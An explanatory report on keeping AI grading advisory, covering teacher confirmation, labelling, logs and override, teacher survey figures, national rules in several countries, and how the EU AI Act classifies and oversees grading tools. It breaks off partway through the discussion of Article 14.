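# Human Control of AI Grading: Advisory Marks, Labelled Feedback, Logs and Teacher Override

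## What does it mean for AI grading to be advisory?

AI grading is the use of software to mark student work and write comments on it. Today that software is mostly a large language model, a program that generates text, like those behind ChatGPT. Schools, universities and exam bodies are trying it on essays, short answers, reports and code. A growing number of rules allow the software to advise but not to give the final grade, which goes on the student's official record, or to issue an academic warning, a formal notice that the student's results put their standing, progression or enrolment at risk.

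An AI output is advisory if it has no effect until a responsible person adopts it. A suggested 62 on a teacher's screen becomes a mark only through confirmation, when the teacher adopts it as their own judgement. If the system records the 62 because a deadline passed without anyone acting, that is auto-confirmation, and the output was never advisory, even if the school's policy describes it that way.

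### From submission to official record

Take an invented case. A student's essay carries 40% of a course, an exam carries the other 60%, and the pass mark is 40.

When the student uploads the essay to the university's learning platform, AI software may estimate whether a machine wrote it, and some teachers consider that estimate when grading. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 American school teachers and found that 26% of those who had used AI detection software relied on it at least a little for grading.

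A language model may also suggest a mark, such as 36. A teaching assistant could suggest the same mark, and courses already treat some human marks as provisional. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský, 2026) describes a Czech cybersecurity course in which five instructors one year and six the next each graded part of the student reports. No machine was involved, but the instructors' marks were in effect advisory because the main instructor then checked them and could change them.

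The AI produces comments along with the number. Carnegie Mellon University's *Generative AI for Grading & Feedback* tells its instructors to check and edit AI comments before students see them. The essay in this example is summative, meaning it counts towards a recorded result, and so is a weekly quiz worth 5%. If the student had submitted a draft for advice, the assessment would be formative, meaning it guides further learning. No mark would be recorded, so an advisory rule on grades would have little to apply to.

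The lecturer then reads the essay, disagrees with the 36 and enters 42, which becomes the confirmed mark. AI can also shape this step. Gradescope, a marking platform that Carnegie Mellon's instructors use, groups similar answers for a grader to score as a batch, so one human decision may set the marks of many students.

The remaining steps are mostly arithmetic. The student got 39 in the exam, so the course grade is 0.4 × 42 + 0.6 × 39 = 40.2, a pass. With the machine's essay mark of 36, it would have been 37.8, a fail. If the university sends an academic warning to anyone who fails a course, the six-mark difference on one essay also determines whether the student gets one. AI can be used at this stage too, in software that identifies struggling students from their data. OECD's *Teaching for today’s world* reports that in the 2024 round of TALIS, an international teacher survey, 25% of teachers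 who used AI said they used it to review data on student participation or performance.

Nobody exercised any judgement after the lecturer typed 42. Unless the university adds a later check, confirming the essay mark is the only decision a person makes, which is why advisory rules emphasise it so heavily.

### How a language model marks

A general-purpose language model has no built-in marking scale for a particular assignment. Someone supplies the scale in the prompt, the text given to the model along with the student's work.

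In the Czech course, teams of students wrote a summary of a phishing incident for the university's management. A simple rubric (the list of criteria and points) gave them one point each for mentioning the incident reports received, the contact with affected users and the reset of their passwords, the shutdown of the phishing site, and the security advisory. Kafle and colleagues wrote a prompt with a role ("You are an instructor"), a description of the task, this rubric, a model report and an instruction to award 0 or 1 on every criterion with brief feedback. The language model returned scores and comments in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can process. Looser prompts ran quickly but were not accurate enough. Even with the full prompt, agreement with the human marks varied widely by criterion. One small model matched them on 97% of summaries for the site shutdown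 and on 69% for the incident reports.

Designers make several choices that a student never sees. One is whether to ask for a single overall score or a score for each trait. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tested both on small models. For the trait version, the model received the essay once for each trait, such as organization or style, with instructions to ignore everything else and score from 0 to 10. The study's program also moved any score outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, which happened twice in 21,584 calls. Another choice is how much of the rubric to include in the prompt. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) used one prompt with only the trait names and a scale, and another with the full text describing what earns each score.

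AI can also help write the rubric. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) describes prompting a model to give a rationale and then a rating. The researchers then show a model examples of its scores next to the scores they wanted, and prompt it to propose a new rubric that would bring the two closer. A teacher who confirms a mark produced this way is also relying on a rubric that AI helped write, and should probably know that.

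An AI grader can give the same essay a different mark on a second run. Carnegie Mellon's guide cites a test in which ChatGPT-4, given identical material ten times, assigned the same grade only 68% of the time. Researchers can remove most of this variation by setting a model to always pick its most probable output, but this does not make the mark more accurate.

This procedure does not itself make the score advisory. The school's software can send a score in a labelled field to a teacher's screen or straight into the gradebook. The model's output is the same in both cases, and only a few lines of the software's code differ.

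### Answer keys and older scoring engines

Answer-key scoring is much simpler. A person decides in advance which options are correct, and the program checks each student's answers against this key. All the judgement is in the key, which anyone can inspect. Canvas, a common learning platform, marks multiple-choice and matching questions this way.

In 1966 the American psychologist Ellis Page made the case for machine essay scoring with Project Essay Grade. He distinguished the intrinsic qualities of good writing, which a computer could not measure, from approximations that it could compute. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the program as estimating scores by simple regression on features such as essay length and word frequency. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*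 (2026) reports that the program's scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.71 to 0.78. A program could therefore score essays much as human raters did without measuring whether the argument was good, and critics of machine scoring have raised this objection ever since.

Commercial use came three decades later. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) dates the Intelligent Essay Assessor, a system for undergraduate essays, to 1997. It dates the first commercial use of e-rater, from the American testing organisation ETS, to February 1999. E-rater combined measures of grammar, usage, mechanics, style and organization in a regression. By 2016, Taghipour and Ng had a neural network that learned its own features from scored essays. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* notes that, on a standard set of student essays, this network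 agreed with human marks more closely than scoring based on hand-picked features.

All these engines learned their scale from scripts that people had already marked. Testing bodies often used them as a second rater beside a human, which is a kind of advisory role. A language model needs no marked scripts, which makes it attractive to a teacher with thirty essays and no training set, but also removes a safeguard. The human marks needed to build an older engine also provided something to compare it with, whereas a teacher can paste a rubric into a chatbot and start grading without any such comparison. Carnegie Mellon advises grading a sample by hand first and checking the tool against it.

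*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) points out that language models, unlike older scoring engines, give reasons for a score. A teacher can check a stated reason against the essay. But the reason is also generated text, and a convincing one does not prove that the score is sound.

### Four degrees of automation

Schools can hand over more or less of the job, and an advisory rule draws its line in the middle.

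| What the AI does | What makes the mark official | Permitted under an advisory rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts comments only | The teacher reads the work and sets the mark | Yes |
| Suggests a mark | The teacher confirms the suggestion or replaces it | Yes |
| Gives a mark that stands unless someone objects | Silence, usually until a deadline | No |
| Gives the final mark | The output itself | No |

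People disagree about whether AI grading is advisory if the AI's mark stands unless a teacher objects. A school could in good faith call this human oversight, because a teacher can step in at any time. But if a teacher with 150 scripts reviews none of them over a busy weekend, the AI's marks go into the record unchecked and nobody notices. If the AI could only suggest marks, the 150 students would have no results on Monday and somebody would ask why.

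The distinction between advisory and automatic grading is clear in the rules but can blur in practice. A teacher who clicks "accept all" has confirmed the marks, but may have exercised no more judgment than one who let the deadline pass. Requiring confirmation makes a person answerable for the mark, which is worth having, but it cannot by itself ensure that the person read the essay. A drafted comment about weak evidence and muddled structure also suggests a low mark, even with no number attached.

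Hardly anyone minds that a program's score on a multiple-choice quiz is final rather than advisory, presumably because a person settled every answer beforehand. An essay has to be judged as it is marked, and that judgement may need knowledge the software lacks. *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Stephens, 2026) reports Victor Lee of Stanford University's argument that leaving AI to make all the decisions is bad policy because it has no contextual information about the students.

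An advisory rule tends to come with four duties. Confirmation means that a responsible person adopts each result before it counts. Labelling means that the school tells students when AI produced all or part of their feedback or mark. Logging means keeping a usage log, which records when and how someone used AI on a piece of work and what happened to the output. Override means that the teacher can reject or replace the suggested result, as the lecturer did with the 36.

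### How many teachers mark with AI

In the Ipsos poll, which ran from 27 April to 5 May 2026, about 9% of teachers had used AI to grade or give written feedback on student work, fewer than the general talk about AI in schools would suggest. Overall, 62% of teachers had used AI for their work, and 15% of those users ticked "Grading or providing written feedback on student work" as a task it had helped with.

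English figures are similar. For the National Education Union's *State of education*, 9,408 state school teachers answered the question "What do you use AI for?" in February 2026. Although 76% used AI for something, only 7% used it for marking. That share was 10% in secondary schools, up from 6% a year before, and 5% in primary schools. The respondents were all members of one union, but a YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers in June 2026 found a similar rate. Kenney reports in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* that eight in ten used AI and 8% of those users marked or graded with it, which is roughly 6% of all the teachers polled.

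Internationally, 26% of teachers who used AI in the 2024 TALIS survey used it to assess or grade student work. An average of 36% of teachers across the OECD used AI, so the share of all teachers using it for this purpose is again about 9%. The survey's definition of AI went well beyond language models, and the data are now two years old.

Two results differ from the rest. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 16% of American teachers used AI tools to grade at least once a month. The survey, of 2,232 public school teachers in March and April 2025, asked how often they used AI for each task, which may draw more positive answers than a tick-list does. This difference in wording is a more likely explanation for the gap than a fall in use between 2025 and 2026. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that 46% of AI users in a late 2025 poll of English teachers used it for marking.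 That figure looks like a misprint, because Wespieser concludes that most use does not involve marking, and the 46 appears between 39 and 11 in a list otherwise in descending order.

AI grading is also uncommon in universities. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation* cites a figure of 11% for American faculty who use AI to grade at some level. That figure apparently comes from the survey of 1,057 faculty members by the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) and Elon University (2026). The University of British Columbia (UBC) found that 7% of the 288 faculty there who used generative AI in teaching graded with it, while 18% drafted feedback with it.

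Many teachers who grade with AI have no rules for doing so, including any that make its marks advisory. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers in February and March 2026. It found that 58% had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those with some guidance on grading, 36% said it encouraged them to use AI, 10% said it discouraged them, and 54% said it did neither.

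## Which rules forbid automatic final grades, and how binding are they?

Greece has a clear and binding ban. Since May 2026, its secondary schools may not leave a decision about a student's performance entirely to AI. China's rules address grading more directly, but they are guidance and carry no penalty. Vietnam and Russia have more general rules that reserve decisions for the teacher. The United Arab Emirates requires human oversight of AI in schools but apparently has no specific rule on marking.

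These texts differ greatly in legal force. A ministerial decision published in an official gazette binds the people it covers, while a ministry's instruction binds the offices and schools below it. Guidance describes good practice and usually becomes binding only when a school or local authority turns it into a rule. A draft or a minister's speech only shows what a government intends. Readers can't tell which kind a text is from its wording alone, because guidance often uses "must not" as freely as law does.

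### Greece's ban on fully automated assessment

The Greek rule is a joint decision of the education and digital governance ministries, numbered 55909/Δ6/2026 according to Dnews' *Το νέο πλαίσιο για τη χρήση της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στα σχολεία*. The Government Gazette published it on 12 May 2026 as B 2639, and it has been in force since then, according to ipaideia.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα σχολεία*. Its central clause bars AI from making fully automated decisions about the performance of students or teachers. Another requires suitably trained staff to supervise, check and evaluate the AI's output in every case.

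Carassava's *Digital Guardrails* describes the rules as binding. ipaidia.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα σχολεία* reports that teachers, students, parents and suppliers of AI systems must comply. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, says the decision aligns with the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

The ban covers only "fully" automated grading. A teacher who reads an essay, looks at a suggested 14 out of 20 and enters it has made the decision, so advisory marks remain legal. A system that sends its marks straight into the gradebook breaks the rule. A mark that stands unless a teacher objects by a deadline is a harder case, because a school could argue that it is not fully automated. The duty to check outputs largely defeats that argument, since a teacher who lets the deadline pass has checked nothing. Together, the ban and the duty to check come close to requiring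 teachers to confirm marks. But neither the official summary nor the press accounts mention a clause on deadlines or on how teachers should show that they checked.

It is less clear whether Greek teachers may use AI for marking. Cedefop reports the ministry's clarification that the use of AI is optional and "will not be linked to student assessment". This could mean that AI must play no part in assessment, or that a student's marks must not depend on whether the student agrees to use AI. The second reading fits better, because ipaideia.gr describes a clause under which refusing to take part cannot affect a student's standing or assessment, and because a ban on *fully* automated assessment would be unnecessary if AI had no role in assessment.

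Students as well as teachers can decline to take part, so a teacher who wanted AI suggestions for a whole class would presumably have to mark some essays without them. The teacher would also have to remove personal details from the essays first, because the decision bars anyone from entering names, registration numbers, photographs, grades, progress reports, disciplinary data or health data into an AI system. An essay with the name removed is probably acceptable, though one about the student's own illness may not be.

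The decision covers in-person and distance teaching in Greek secondary schools, but not primary schools or universities. It is unclear whether it covers private secondary schools, because Cedefop describes the framework as applying only to public ones, while ipaideia.gr says it applies to all secondary schools in the country.

### China's guidance on essays and open tasks

China's nearest equivalent is in two documents. The earlier one, the Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), written by one of the ministry's steering committees, calls for stronger human review and for schools to "put an end to the direct use of AI outputs as assessment conclusions". The later one, a list of teachers' duties, is softer. It says teachers "shall avoid" evaluating students directly with AI-generated content, but it prohibits them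 outright from letting AI answer students' questions directly and from entering personal information or exam questions into AI tools.

The other document, *教师生成式人工智能应用指引*, is a set of guidelines for teachers on generative AI, written to carry out a notice from the ministry's general office. It is more precise about grading. Teachers must not use AI's automatic marking of essays, artworks or open-ended assignments directly as a student's final evaluation. They may let AI automatically mark objective questions and what the guidelines call structured subjective questions. For essays and reports, AI may do a first marking against criteria the teacher supplies, and the teacher then concentrates on the student's thinking and originality.

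The boundary between structured and open tasks is hard to draw. The Czech phishing summaries described earlier look structured because they earn a point for each required fact, but they are also reports, which the guidelines list among subjective assignments. If they count as structured, a Chinese teacher following the guidelines could let the small model tested on them mark them automatically, even though it matched the human markers much better on some points than on others.

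The word "directly" also needs interpretation. Another clause strictly forbids teachers from using any AI-generated content without review, which it defines as checking the facts, the values expressed and the suitability for the students. A teacher who reads the essay and then accepts the AI's mark has clearly done this, but one who accepts it after skimming the AI's comments may believe they have too.

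Neither document specifies a penalty for teachers or an authority to impose one. The Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 guide introduces it as a set of best practices. The teacher guidelines leave local authorities to write detailed rules and schools to add the guidance to their own regulations. So whether a teacher in China breaks a rule by letting AI grade an essay depends largely on the province and the school.

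### Vietnam's letter, draft and speech

Vietnam has one instrument in use and another that was still a draft when the press described it. The first, official letter 6020, sets out the education ministry's digital priorities for the 2026–27 school year. It is an administrative instruction to the bodies under the ministry, not legislation. Báo Mới's *Trường học phải quy định rõ trường hợp được và không được* reports that every educational institution must issue its own AI rules, stating which uses it permits, restricts and forbids. Staff must verify all AI results for accuracy and suitability. AI may support testing and assessment, but it cannot replace the professional responsibility of teachers and managers or their authority to decide.

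A final grade is the teacher's decision, so a school that let software set one would not be following the letter. But the letter does not appear to mention grades by name. Each school also writes its own list of forbidden uses, so two schools in the same town could treat AI marking differently.

The draft circular on technology in higher education would be binding if the ministry adopted it. VietTimes and Người Lao Động describe it as open for public comment, and neither reports its adoption. The draft would let universities use AI to build question banks, run tests, mark them and analyse the results. The AI would have to support lecturers without replacing them, and it could not distort the results. VietTimes adds that universities would have to keep complete, traceable assessment data, and Người Lao Động mentions published assessment criteria and a procedure for re-marking. The draft would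 also apply to companies that supply AI platforms to universities.

A deputy education minister, Phạm Quang Hưng, has been more explicit than either text. Báo Mới's *Ứng dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo thế nào* reports that he told schools at a conference in Ho Chi Minh City on 18 September that AI may suggest, draft and analyse, while the teacher must verify, decide and take professional responsibility. He added that AI must not make the final decision on assessment or on learners' rights and interests. This is nearly a complete rule for keeping AI marks advisory, and it would also cover academic warnings, but a speech is not binding.

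### Russia and the United Arab Emirates

Russia's education ministry issued recommendations on AI in schools in September 2026. According to the summary in Российская газета's *Критическое мышление, безопасность, ответственность* (2026), the teacher always makes the final decision and is responsible for the consequences of using AI. The summary mentions no ban on automatic grades. It lists analysing students' performance and keeping electronic gradebooks and reports among the tasks for which teachers may use AI, so AI may help with the records that hold students' grades.

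That permission fits awkwardly with another recommendation, that teachers must not upload grades or students' personal data to AI services. Data that could identify a child need separate parental consent, with the risks explained. The ministry presumably expects teachers to analyse grades inside state education systems, which it advises them to prefer, along with services built on Russian models.

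The Emirati ministry took a stricter tone, sending schools a guide with 25 prohibitions for 2026 and stressing that compliance was mandatory, according to Gulf News' *Ministry issues 25 strict rules to protect integrity, privacy and exam fairness*. Most of the prohibitions concern what students do, such as handing in AI-written work or using AI in official exams, but two could apply to a teacher's marking. One forbids anyone to use AI tools in an educational setting without direct human oversight, and the other forbids schools to adopt AI-generated content without verifying that it is accurate and fits the curriculum.

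If a mark counts as AI-generated content, a school that recorded it unchecked would breach the second of these. That reading is plausible, but the ministry seems to have had lesson materials in mind. Its later guide for parents does not clarify whether marks count, since the account in البيان's *الإمارات تحدد ضوابط استخدام «الذكاء الاصطناعي» في التعليم* (2026) covers only how children use AI for schoolwork.

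### A university's own rules

A university can attach consequences to its rules more easily than a ministry can to its guidance, because it employs the lecturers. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *上海交通大学关于在教育教学中使用 AI的规范* shows how a university can do this, although it does not explicitly ban AI grades.

The trial rules sort every use of AI into one of four tiers: prohibited, limited, encouraged or open. A use is prohibited if it carries high risk, or if teachers and students unanimously oppose it after discussion. The university must publicly list prohibited uses. Limited uses need specific conditions and regular reassessment, based on privacy, the effect on learning, and compliance with the law and university rules. If teachers and students still disagree, a university committee on AI in teaching can decide the tier.

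Automatic grading could fall into any of the first three tiers. Under the rules, teachers may reasonably use AI to track and assess students' progress, but staff should avoid replacing teaching tasks completely. A lecturer would have to consult the prohibited list to know whether AI may set a mark. This approach is flexible and, unlike the national texts, involves students in the decision. However, students cannot tell from the rules alone whether a person will decide their grade.

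The lecturer is primarily responsible for any AI used in a course. The university may hold lecturers accountable for using an unregistered or risky tool, which is a more definite consequence than any in the two Chinese national documents.

### The rules side by side

In the table, "none" means the instrument's text has no such clause, and "none reported" means the official summary or press accounts of the instrument mention none.

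| Instrument | Legal force | What is barred | Label on AI feedback | Log | Override | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, joint ministerial decision B 2639 (2026) | Binding on secondary schools | Fully automated assessment of students or teachers | None reported; general information for students and parents | Record of data processing | Implied by the duty to check outputs | "Prescribed penalties" for unlawful use; none reported for grading |
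| China, school guide (2025) | Guidance | Direct use of AI outputs as assessment conclusions | None | None | Implied by human review | None |
| China, teacher guidelines | Guidance | Direct use of AI marking of essays, art and open tasks as the final evaluation | None; labels apply to other work | None | Implied by the duty to review | None |
| Vietnam, official letter 6020 (2026–27) | Administrative instruction | Replacing teachers' authority to decide | None reported | None reported | Implied by that authority | None reported |
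| Vietnam, draft higher-education circular | None unless adopted | Replacing lecturers in assessment | Disclosure of AI use when required | Complete, traceable data | Re-marking procedure | Left to each university |
| Russia, ministry recommendations (2026) | Guidance | No ban on automatic grades reported; the teacher decides | "Created with AI" on AI text; feedback not named | None reported | Implied by the teacher's final decision | None reported |
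| UAE, classroom guide (2026) | Ministry calls compliance mandatory | AI use without direct human oversight | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trial rules | Internal university rules | Whatever is on the prohibited list | AI-generated information needs a label | AI-generated information must be traceable | None for marks | Accountability for unregistered or risky tools |

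None of these instruments combines all five elements: a ban on automatic grades and warnings, labelled feedback, usage logs, an override with written reasons, and a ban on auto-confirmation. Vietnam's draft has the most parts of such a rule, since it combines a supporting role for AI with traceable records, disclosure and re-marking. But the accounts of it mention no deadlines and no duty to give reasons for changing a suggested mark.

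### Academic warnings

The rules differ most on academic warnings. Greece bars schools from using AI to profile individual students, and from using data from AI systems to make decisions about students' personality, behaviour or rights. Schools also may not enter grades or progress reports into AI tools. The accounts of the Greek decision don't mention warnings, but these restrictions would make it hard for a school to use AI to identify failing students, let alone to send them formal notices.

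China encourages such systems. *教师生成式人工智能应用指引* lets schools use AI to combine data on grades, attendance and participation in school activities, identify students whose behaviour looks abnormal, and generate warnings with a preliminary analysis. The 2025 guide also lets schools generate reports warning of a psychological crisis, but cautions that biased algorithms may misjudge disadvantaged groups.

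The teacher guidelines use the word 预警, which also forms part of 学业预警, the usual Chinese term for an academic warning. In practice, these prompts are advisory, because they go to staff as a basis for early help and are not formal notices that put a student's enrolment at risk. The guidelines stop teachers from turning an AI's essay mark directly into the final evaluation, but they have no similar clause to stop schools from turning an AI's prompt directly into a formal warning. A student would have to rely on the general duty to review AI content.

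The statement by Vietnam's deputy minister comes closest to covering warnings as well as grades, since a warning clearly affects a learner's interests. Russia's recommendations let teachers use AI to identify learning difficulties, and the teacher would also make the final decision on any action that follows.

### Labels, logs and overrides

A rule can leave the decision with a teacher without requiring anyone to tell the student what part AI played in it. According to an English-language Dnews report, schools in Greece must explain to students, parents and teachers how the AI systems operate, which data they collect, how long they keep the data and what rights people have. A student would learn from this that the school uses AI, but not whether AI wrote the comment on a particular essay.

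Russian teachers have a duty that might cover that comment. If they present AI text as their own, they should say that they used AI, rework the text themselves and mark it "Created with AI". On an ordinary reading, feedback on an essay is text that the teacher presents as their own. But the ministry's examples of AI material are items such as lesson notes, tests and presentations, so many teachers will assume that the label is only for that kind of material.

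China's teacher guidelines require students to state where they used AI and teachers to declare its use in research. For comments about students, the guidelines instead call on teachers to rely on real observation and avoid empty or formulaic phrases. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's rules are broader and require any information produced with AI to be traceable and labelled.

Logging requirements are rarer. Newsbomb's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη μπαίνει στα σχολεία* lists the recording of all processing procedures among the Greek safeguards. In data protection, such a record usually describes what categories of data an organisation handles and why. It would not necessarily show that the AI suggested 11 for an essay and the teacher entered 14. Greek schools must also delete data from AI systems after three years at most, so even a detailed log would be temporary. Vietnam's draft is stronger on this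 point because universities would have to control the whole assessment process and keep data that make it traceable afterwards.

Most of these instruments only imply that teachers can override the software. If a teacher has to check the output and make the decision, the teacher must be free to reject the output. None of the instruments seems to require a reason for doing so, which spares teachers some paperwork but leaves schools with no record of how often their staff disagree with the software, or why. Vietnam's re-marking procedure instead lets a student challenge a result that a lecturer has already accepted.

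### Who would enforce them

Greece's law is binding, but the penalty for breaking the grading clause is unclear. According to a separate ipaidia.gr article, using AI for acts contrary to national or EU law is unlawful and carries the prescribed penalties. This wording suggests that the penalties are set out elsewhere, and the accounts do not identify one for a teacher who lets AI set a grade. The consequence for students is much clearer, since a teacher who finds that a student broke the AI rules may take this into account when assessing the student's work.

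Each Greek school that uses AI must also appoint a teacher to coordinate and monitor its use. The head normally chooses from teachers who have expressed interest, so the person watching for automatic grading will usually have their own classes to teach. Cedefop describes the coordinator as a contact point for safety and data protection, and mentions no power to overturn a grade.

Vietnam's letter requires provincial education departments to monitor and inspect schools' digital work, review it after the first semester and report to the ministry before 15 June 2027. The departments must also rate themselves on how far they have adopted AI, but a province could do well on that measure even if its teachers accepted every suggested mark without checking it. The deputy minister seems aware of this danger, since he told the September conference to judge success by educational results and not by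 the number of accounts or pieces of software.

Elsewhere the authorities mostly try to control which tools schools use. The Emirati ministry bans any generative AI tool it has not approved for the classroom. China's 2025 guide asks education authorities to keep a "whitelist" of permitted tools, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University requires registration. In Greece the education ministry must assess the data-protection risks of each system before schools start using it, and again after any substantial change. These checks are practical because a ministry can examine a few dozen products but cannot watch thousands of teachers mark essays. They can keep a bad grading tool out of schools, but they cannot show whether a teacher accepts every mark from an approved tool without opening an essay.

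## What does the EU AI Act require of a grading system?

The EU AI Act classes most software that marks student work as high-risk, which brings heavier duties, and requires that a person be able to oversee and overrule it. The Act does not ban automatic grades. The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, such as a school, which uses it. Greece's ban on fully automated assessment may align with the Act, as Cedefop says, but it goes further.

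### Which grading tools count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, and its third point covers education. Media & Learning (2026) reproduces the four entries, which concern admissions, the evaluation of learning outcomes, the level of education a person can access, and the detection of prohibited behaviour in tests. Grading comes under the second entry, point 3(b), which also covers evaluation used to steer a student's learning.

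The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that these uses are listed because they can determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. It adds that badly designed systems can perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

A tool's risk class depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's documentation. But the tool must first be an AI system, and not all automated software is. An answer-key program for multiple-choice quizzes probably isn't, because a person wrote every rule it applies.

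Some tools on the list still escape the high-risk category. The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
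- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour or their performance at work.

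The provider decides whether its own product is exempt. It must document its reasoning before selling the product, register the product in an EU database and show the reasoning to a national authority on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the registration requirement but kept it, on the ground that registration is crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

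The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, with many examples from education. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow them.

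### Four tools tested against the exceptions

The same kind of tool can be high-risk or not, depending on its intended use.

| Tool | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar checker | Corrects a teacher's exam paper, or a learner's own practice | Counts errors that cost students marks |
| Feedback drafter | Writes comments that only the student uses | Writes comments that help the teacher decide a grade |
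| Mark suggester | Scores practice that students do for themselves | Proposes a mark for work that counts |
| Checker of finished marks | Flags a teacher's unusual marks for a person to review | Profiles students, or changes marks itself |

The European Commission gives the example of software that checks a teacher's exam paper for grammatical errors, ambiguous wording and inconsistencies with the rubric. This software is exempt because the teacher has already written the exam and still decides what goes in it. Software that edits a teacher's finished comments would presumably be exempt for the same reason. Language apps that students use by choice, and that don't count towards a credential, fall outside point 3(b) altogether.

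Suppose a grammar checker counts the errors in a French essay, and the count determines 10 of the 50 marks. The software is now evaluating a learning outcome. Its provider would struggle to defend calling the counting a narrow procedural task, because the count decides a fifth of the mark.

The **feedback drafter** is the hardest of the four to classify. The Commission excludes a pronunciation tool from the category because students use its feedback to improve and teachers do not use it to grade them. It includes a learning assistant that mainly gives students ongoing advice, because teachers also use its reports to decide end-of-period grades. A feedback drafter for summative essays looks closer to the learning assistant if the teacher reads the comments before choosing a mark.

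If the teacher sets the mark first and then asks for comments explaining it, the provider could argue that the software only improves finished work. This argument would be stronger if the software could not draft anything until the teacher entered a mark.

The Commission's examples also seem narrower than the law. They depend largely on whether the output affects a final grade, but point 3(b) expressly includes evaluation used to steer learning, which appears to describe formative assessment. A court could decide that a tool that evaluates compulsory practice essays is high-risk even if no mark enters the record.

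The **mark suggester** is clearly high-risk when the work counts. In the Commission's first example, tests, quizzes and exams count towards a final evaluation, and the system evaluates them by "analysing the results of assignments and proposing grades". The tool is therefore high-risk even if it is used only for a weekly quiz worth 5%.

An advisory system proposes grades, and the law firms Cuatrecasas and Freshfields both read the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category. On that reading, a company could not avoid the duties by promising that a teacher will confirm every mark. The exception for preparatory work does not seem to apply either, because the Commission's example is software that drafts questions for a teacher to use in an assessment, whereas a system that suggests marks carries out the assessment itself.

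A grade calculator, by contrast, is exempt if it only computes a weighted average of existing grades, because that is a narrow procedural task. It could combine the lecturer's essay mark with the exam mark from the earlier example. In the Commission's example, a teacher uses the average to inform the final evaluation.

**Checker of finished marks.** The Commission describes a tool that analyses how instructors grade over time. If an instructor who usually gives high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low ones to a group that did it in the same way, the tool flags the change. A person investigates and may adjust the grades, but the software cannot change them. The Commission considers this tool exempt.

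The rule on profiling could still apply to it. A version that also flagged a student for scoring 42 when they usually score 70 would evaluate the student as well as the marking. The Commission seems to set a low threshold for profiling, since it counts software that allocates school places using home addresses and sibling attendance.

Even the exempt version arguably profiles teachers, because it evaluates how an individual teacher does part of their job. The Act's rule protects "natural persons", which includes teachers, and the Commission's example does not address this. A provider worried about it could have the tool compare courses or year groups instead of named teachers.

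The Commission's examples do not include AI detectors, which some American teachers rely on when grading. The closest example is homework plagiarism software, which the Commission places outside the entry on cheating in tests because the software does not monitor students live. An AI detector for homework would probably also fall outside that entry, but it might fall under point 3(b) if its provider intends teachers to use its estimate when setting marks.

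General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly, because the provider may never have intended them for grading. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system into a high-risk one becomes its new provider. The original provider must supply documentation and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out such changes. A university that built its own marking tool on a chatbot could therefore have a provider's duties but little help from the company behind the model. It is less clear whether a teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot would become a provider.

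### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 mainly concerns how a provider designs a high-risk system. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The safeguards must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

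Paragraph 4 sets out in five clauses what the system must enable its human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

**Clause (a)** requires that teachers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it runs. A single accuracy figure may not be enough to show those limits. In the Czech cybersecurity course, one small model matched the human marks far better on some criteria than on others. Teachers would need figures for each criterion to know which scores to check most carefully. They would also need to be able to spot unexpected behaviour, such as a sudden drop in one class's marks.

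**Clause (b)** calls for awareness of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act stresses this for systems that give people recommendations for their decisions, as advisory grading does. The clause does not require anyone to measure how often teachers accept the suggested mark. A provider might try to comply with an on-screen warning, but teachers could stop noticing it after the first few essays.

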